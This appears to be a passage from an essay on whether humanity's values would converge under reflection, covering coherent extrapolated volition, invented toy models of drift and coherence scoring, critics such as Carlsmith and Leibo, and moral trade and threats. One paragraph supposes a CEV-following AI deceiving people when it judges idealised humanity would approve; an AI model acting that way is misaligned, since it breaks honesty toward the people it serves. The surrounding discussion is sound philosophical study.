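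The comparison is fair for the kind of agreement they have in mind. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even a small remaining disagreement could leave each side without most of what it wants. They place more hope in trade between people with different values. Basic norms require much less agreement. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of experience can both forbid murder, as can a utilitarian and a priest in Orissa.

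Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people with different values listing the improvements they would make to the world. Both lists might begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and diverge only much further down. Their argument is therefore strong evidence against near-perfect agreement on the best future, but much weaker evidence against agreement on a few basic norms.

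They give a reason to be cautious about agreement at the top of the list. Health and wealth help people achieve almost any goal, so people can agree on them while wanting different things in the end. For example, people who think only pleasure matters and people who think well-being consists in getting what one wants both favour good health. With much better technology, the first group might aim for constant bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, which the second group might consider a poor life.

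Some shared norms, like health, may be valuable because they help people pursue whatever they care about. A rule against theft does this, but the powerful might abandon it if they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. A norm against cruelty seems less likely to be abandoned, because most people dislike cruelty for its own sake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also question the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens. They think that agreement on such a narrow target would require something in the world that draws different minds to it, such as much better arguments for the correct view. This is plausible for exact agreement, but agreement on basic norms might need only feelings that nearly all humans share, such as pity and attachment to their children, whether or not aliens have them.

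### Drifting apart and moving together

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart. Since people have done little moral reflection so far, their present agreement may not last if they reflect further.

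How far this holds depends on what each step of reflection does, as a toy model can illustrate. Nobody has measured the model's parameters. In it, two people's views start 2 units apart on a line, which might represent how much weight they give to family compared with fairness. Each person takes 100 steps of reflection.

Suppose first that every step is random, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, and that the two people's steps are independent. The variances add up to 100 for each person. The root-mean-square distance between them, which is the square root of the average squared distance, becomes

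√(2² + 100 + 100) = √204 ≈ 14.3 units.

Suppose instead that nothing is random and each step shrinks the gap by a tenth. The distance becomes

2 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005 units.

The same starting point can therefore lead to wide disagreement or to almost perfect agreement. Real reflection could also fall between these extremes. People who hear the same argument may move in the same direction, or may move closer together while chance still affects each of them.

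| What each step does | Root-mean-square distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves each person at random, independently | 14.3 |
| Moves each person at random, but with a correlation of 0.9 between them | 4.9 |
| Moves both people by exactly the same amount | 2 |
| Shrinks the gap by a tenth, then moves each person at random, independently | 3.2 |
| Shrinks the gap by a tenth, with no random movement | 0.00005 |

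When steps both shrink the gap and move people at random, the two people end up further apart than they began, but the distance levels off at about 3.2 units. Each person might instead move steadily towards a different destination, perhaps because of what they learned as children. The final gap would then be the distance between the destinations, and further reflection would not reduce it.

Correcting factual mistakes should bring people's views closer together, because the facts are the same for everyone. In Dallas, the gap between the parties did shrink over the weekend. In the citizens' assembly, separate groups moved in the same direction on some questions, which is more like the case of correlated steps.

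The order effects among philosophers look more like random changes of view, because the case someone considers first is often a matter of chance. The split between the three main moral theories is consistent with either random changes or reflection leading different people toward different endpoints, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

Real reflection will probably bring people closer where they disagree about facts. Where they weigh values differently, it may leave them apart or let their views drift. If moral realism is true, good arguments might bring them together on those questions too.

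In the model, views can also drift without limit, but human feelings may prevent this. When an argument leads people towards approving of torture, they usually take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. If nearly everyone kept that reaction, two people could come to disagree widely about equality, or about which experiences are best, and still share a norm against torture.

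## How far humanity's extrapolated values would cohere

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for acting on the wishes that people would share after reflection, even if they still disagreed about much else. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* to answer what a superintelligent AI should do if its programmers could make it do whatever they intended. He did not want the programmers to give the AI their own moral principles, because those principles could be wrong and an AI acting on them might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The AI would instead work out what people would want under better conditions and act where their wishes agreed.

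### Extrapolating one person

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what an improved version of that person would want.

In the proposal, Yudkowsky asks what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes, and thinking faster would give him time to consider more arguments. Becoming more the person he wished to be could change his aims as well. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies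 killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

Growing up together means that the AI would also model how people influence each other, because nobody develops their values alone. Such influence could bring people closer together, as discussion did for the voters in Dallas. But people can also come to agree through conformity, so the AI would need a way to tell persuasion from pressure. Yudkowsky answers that people's own wishes should determine which influences count. As with Carlsmith's best voting procedure, that requires an initial method for finding out what those wishes are.

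### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three measures to describe how far the AI could rely on an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

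A member of a feuding clan might give up his revenge as soon as he learned that his brother had died by accident. The distance between his current wish and his extrapolated wish would then be short, because he would readily accept the explanation. The distance would be medium if he would give up revenge only after years of education and argument, and long if he would find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible. The extrapolation would show spread if its result depended on whom he happened to meet first, and muddle if he wanted peace during every feud and revenge during every peace.

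Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, provided that these wishes have little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky also thought that blocking something should take less agreement than causing it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He says this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

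Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky stopped requiring the rules about coherence and blocking in the starting design. He reasoned that if every change needed broad agreement, people might never correct the programmers' first mistakes. He now treated the rules as features that humanity might want in a pleasant world. He intended the whole proposal only as a starting process for asking humanity what should replace it, and said he might scrap it within a year.

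He still kept the basic idea. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims. He thinks the first advanced AI should perform a limited task instead. People who expect coherent extrapolated volition to give different answers might still agree in advance to pursue it afterwards, much as scientists who disagree about a measurement can agree on an experiment.

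The restatement also explains what the AI should do when people disagree. If nearly everyone wants to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but people never agree on pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings alone. If people's wishes seemed to cohere nowhere, Yudkowsky would first suspect the extrapolation method. Changing the method once or twice is reasonable, but changing it until it finds agreement would mean assuming that agreement exists. He accepts this, and in 2004 he suggested a limit of three attempts.

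### A hundred people and three questions

Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, but an invented formula can illustrate how his original rules could work. Suppose the AI extrapolates 100 people and gives each person's wish a strength from 0 to 10, after reducing it for spread and muddle. It adds up the strengths on each side, subtracts the opposition from the support, and divides by 10, so the highest possible score is 100. The AI needs a score of 30 to block something and 60 to cause something.

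| Proposal | Support | Opposition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent human extinction | 96 people × 9 = 864 | 4 people × 10 = 40 | 82.4 |
| Ban torture | 85 people × 7 = 595 | 15 people × 6 = 90 | 50.5 |
| Create many more people | 40 people × 6 = 240 | 60 people × 5 = 300 | −6 |

The AI would prevent extinction, although four people think extinction would be the best way to end suffering. It would also stop torture, although 15 people want to keep it for their enemies. It would do nothing about the size of the population. Of the 60 people who oppose a larger population, 35 want to keep it about the same and 25 want a smaller one. If each group supports its own aim with a strength of 6 and everyone else opposes it with a strength of 5, keeping the population about the same scores −11.5 and reducing it scores −22.5.

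The results depend on the thresholds and on the weight given to dissent. If blocking required a score of 60, the AI would allow torture. At 90, it would not even prevent extinction. If each point of opposition counted for more than about 3.3 points of support, the 15 people who want torture could defeat the ban.

Suppose that after more reflection, 75 people supported creating many more people with a strength of 8, and 25 opposed it with a strength of 4. The score would be (600 − 100) ÷ 10 = 50. The AI would still abstain, but if the threshold for causing something were 45, it would start increasing the population. If the same majority wanted equally strongly to stop someone else's plan to increase the population, a score of 50 would be enough for the AI to stop it.

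The programmers would have to choose these numbers before they knew what people's extrapolated wishes were. Yudkowsky accepts that handing a decision to humanity is itself a decision, and that the method matters. What counts as blocking is also unclear. The AI might have to disarm several armies to prevent extinction, and those armies would be unlikely to see this as restraint. Yudkowsky judges by how narrow a range of futures the AI rules out. By that test, a ban on all torture might need more agreement than a ban on one method.

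If the AI abstained and left the size of the population to people, those with the most children or the most power would have the most influence over it. This may be better than imposing one view, but it still favours some of the 100 people over others.

### Shared themes as protective limits

Norms that are universal in form and local in content would fit this asymmetry fairly well. A Semai and a Yanomamö disagree about whether one may hit an opponent in a quarrel, but both would presumably object to a plan that killed their children. Agreement on broad themes could therefore be enough to block outcomes that nearly everyone considers terrible. But the AI could not use it to determine whether the manager should hire her cousin, or what the best possible future is.

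Yudkowsky similarly guessed that people's extrapolated wishes were more likely to agree where the need was more obvious, and suggested that the AI might give humanity emergency first aid without deciding its future. This limited version is the most plausible because it doesn't require people to agree about ultimate aims.

Even protective limits can be vague. If people disagreed about which killings are murder, the AI could prevent only the killings that nearly everyone condemned. Reflection might widen this agreement, particularly if false beliefs about outsiders were limiting it.

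*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should aim at, proposes limits that do not depend on people's extrapolated wishes. The limits require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these are needed to achieve almost any set of goals. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deceptions, but the proposed limits would forbid this.

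Building fixed limits into an AI makes it easier to predict, but it also prevents people from correcting the limits if they turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky refused to build in a list of rights for this reason, and said that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. Still, if a few protections are much more certain than any method of extrapolating people's wishes, it may be safer to fix those protections in advance.

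### Norms that cohere and divide

The definition of coherence does not require the shared wishes to be kind. Brown's list of universals includes revenge and favouring one's own group, so these might survive reflection, just as care for children might. Yudkowsky gives one reason to expect that hateful wishes would not prevail, which is that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, as he says Gandhi did, add up. If 50 members of each of two clans wanted the AI to destroy the other clan, with a strength of 8, the score for destroying either clan would be zero.

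But all 100 people could still support the norm of revenge that keeps their feud going. Their wish to be better people might not help either. Fred wishes he were free of hatred, but someone who grew up in a culture of honour might wish he were quicker to answer an insult. In Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives up his revenge on the Capulets after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The talk would probably persuade him if he valued revenge as a deterrent, but it might not if he thought he owed it to the dead.

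Hatred also fails to cancel out when its victims have no say. Yudkowsky worried that there was a real possibility that 80 per cent of people would be selfish even after extrapolation, and would approve a rule letting people do anything they liked with their own computers, including creating and torturing conscious beings. The rule would not harm anyone whose wishes counted, so only people who cared about fairness would object. His main safeguard in 2004 was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and either approve it or stop the AI, but not change it.

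On Arbital, he proposes a more elaborate check. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes, then determine whether the project's contributors would reject the result, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they would, it would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down.

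This might prevent the torture of artificial beings, but partly by excluding the people who disagreed. Greene made a similar objection to building concern for others into the definition of rationality. Yudkowsky can reply that people who would ignore everyone else have little reason to complain when others ignore them. That is a reasonable defence of the exclusion, but the resulting agreement would no longer include all of humanity.

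Animals would have no vote either, since Yudkowsky would extrapolate only living humans. He thinks the wishes of extrapolated animals might be alarming, and that living people could most easily agree to count each other. People who care about animals would therefore have to use their own share of influence to protect them.

### Doubts about whether enough would cohere

The computer engineer Wei Dai has questioned whether even one person's extrapolated wishes would cohere. In an online discussion in 2008, he asked why anyone should expect coherence from the jumble of drives that evolution left in the human mind. He later argued that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values. If so, an AI could not discover one consistent set of values by simulating a person in many situations. Carlsmith's worry about the order of experiences would then apply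 to everything a person experiences in life.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI should act only where coherence exists. This rule is sensible, but it does not show that any coherence exists. His pizza examples give better support for that claim. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking can describe these preferences, yet the person clearly does not want poison on the pizza. Similarly, people may still want to avoid disaster even when their preferences are too inconsistent to determine what they want most.

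Carlsmith raises a different problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful AI with values even slightly different from ours could produce a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. Carlsmith asks why this would not also apply to differences between people. For example, Yudkowsky thinks a future in which everyone endlessly repeated one perfect experience would be nearly worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. Similarly, people who want to create as much happiness as possible and people who only want to prevent suffering agree on most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer to leave it empty.

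Carlsmith describes the idea that differences in people's values would disappear after reflection as a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He acknowledges that people have similar bodies, genes and minds, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge. Yudkowsky's case for a shared brain design does not show this either.

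The objection is strong against the view that people would agree on how to use the whole universe, but weaker against a proposal for an AI that only blocks what almost everyone rejects. Carlsmith himself thinks many people would create far better futures than the paperclip AI would. His main concern is that nobody should have unchecked power over everyone else. He points out that people already live together without identical values, partly because laws and rival powers restrain them. But he adds that a balance of power is not enough, since people with good aims also need the power to protect themselves.

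In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They prefer to treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people coexist even when they disagree about what is fair.

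They describe coherent extrapolated volition as a form of "mistake theory", which treats disagreements as errors that better thinking would remove. This is only partly fair to Yudkowsky. He gives idealised wishes priority over present ones and expects better information to increase agreement. But in 2004 he also thought it unlikely that everyone would discover the same moral theory, and he allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent. On Arbital, he says different people's moral questions probably differ. His proposal needs some convergence but does not assume it would be complete.

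Leibo and colleagues also cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. As with the philosophers and the voters in Dallas, the conditions were better but not ideal. Their alternative also needs a little agreement, because courts settle disputes more peacefully when both sides accept the judge's authority. They reply that people may obey out of habit, self-interest or fear of force. Such obedience can keep a society stable, but it offers little to a minority whose interests the existing institutions ignore.

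More recent papers on AI also plan for continuing disagreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026) presents its programme as a successor to coherent extrapolated volition, but it does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint and expects many people and organisations to go on pursuing different goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that there is currently no list of values that even ethics experts would all accept. It adds that this lack of agreement neither proves relativism nor shows that an AI could never find a short list of things that nearly everyone would want to prevent.

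### Bargains and threats

People who disagree can still make a deal. On Arbital, Yudkowsky mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which the representatives of each moral view have limited influence and can use most of it on the issues they care about most. Under the scoring rule above, ten people who cared as strongly as possible about animals would score only 10, even if nobody opposed them. In a parliament, they could give up influence over other questions and would probably succeed, because few others would strongly want to hurt animals.

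The essay for Forethought examines moral trade, an exchange that people make because they think it will improve the world. For example, someone who cares about recycling might stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter starts to recycle. A trade might even settle a disagreement about how many people should exist. Those who wanted a familiar kind of society could have our galaxy, and those who wanted as many happy people as possible could have the other galaxies within reach. Both groups could get nearly everything they wanted, but only if the first group did not mind what happened in other galaxies.

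Trade works less well when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example, two groups that each want to devote the universe to their own god might have less to offer each other than either would have to offer an environmentalist. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online exchange with readers, Moorhouse describes a similar split between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who would welcome successors with very different values, but he thinks the two groups might be able to trade. One reader replies that since convergence is unlikely and threats could ruin a bargain, it may be better to keep improving society than to aim for the best possible future.

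Threats are dangerous because someone can gain by offering not to cause harm. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless an animal lover gave up most of their own resources. Even if nobody carried out such a threat, the people who cared most about others could lose the most.

The risk depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version of the parliament, the fallback is that a randomly chosen view takes complete control. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a serious flaw in this, and Yudkowsky accepted it in 2023. Suppose 99 per cent of people would create a world worth +1 to each other, while 1 per cent sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. For the majority, the expected value of the fallback is

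0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than a world worth nothing, so the majority would do better to give the 1 per cent every resource in return for a promise not to create hell. If only 0.1 per cent wanted hell, the fallback would be worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, and they could still demand about a tenth of what the majority would otherwise have had. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the bargaining from this fallback, and that anyone who could not reliably see the problem was not smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. He acknowledged that he might have missed it himself.

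Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that people with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. Although almost everyone could suffer from these threats, anyone who expected to gain from making them would have a reason to reject a ban. The AI could impose the ban without the objectors' consent if enough other people wanted it, but the outcome would again depend on how much opposition its programmers had allowed it to override.
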